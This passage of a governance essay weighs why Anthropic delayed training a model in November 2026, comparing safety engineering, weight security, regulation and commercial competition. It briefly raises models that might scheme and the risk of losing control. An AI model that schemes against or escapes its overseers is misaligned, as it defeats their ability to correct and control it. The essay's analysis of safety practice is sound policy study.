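The decision still resembles good engineering in one respect, because Anthropic acted before training the model, when it could still change the design. The scaling policy permitted the delay. Since April 2026 it has stated that Anthropic might pause even when none of the policy's formal conditions applies. The policy does not seem to have required the delay, since Amodei's remark that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that the condition about a clear lead did not apply.

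### Competition, security and the law

Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had explained the wish to slow down. Its first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. It also linked the risk of losing control to Anthropic's account of its own security incidents. So although no incident directly caused the November delay, the summer's events may have made Anthropic's managers more willing to accept it. The essay cites the August risk report as an example of informing the public, rather than as a basis for deciding when to train.

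Security is at least as good an explanation as safety engineering. Protecting the weights was one of the two stated aims of the delay, and much of the companies' vocabulary, including "threat model", "red-teaming" and "bug bounty", comes from computer security. Security specialists also expect an intelligent adversary, so their methods may have seemed better suited to a model that might scheme.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, before the laws that now require them, so regulation cannot explain how the frameworks began. GovAI reports that these frameworks were a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws now make it harder for a company to abandon its framework or hide a serious incident, even if its managers lose interest in safety cases.

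Commercial competition has mostly discouraged developers from adopting stricter safety practices. Anthropic gave it as the reason for ending its unilateral promise in February 2026, and OpenAI's framework also makes allowance for less careful rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for laws that would require Anthropic and its competitors to conduct risk assessments, allow outside testing and give evaluators the same access as employees.

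Safety engineering probably influenced Google DeepMind's safety-case reviews and the 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy, which credits safety cases directly. It is harder to tell what shaped the form of the later risk reports. Anthropic's policy now contains both of Greenblatt's rules, that outside reviewers have no financial ties to the company and that they check its redactions, but no public document shows that Anthropic took them from him.

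No published example shows a developer deciding to train, pause or release a model because of a hazard analysis or a safety case. Companies may keep such documents private, and a safety case that led managers to reject a design early on might never become public. Anthropic could provide better evidence when the delay ends. Before pretraining starts in January, it could publish the standard it set in November, the argument that it now meets that standard, and the name of whoever had the authority to say no.
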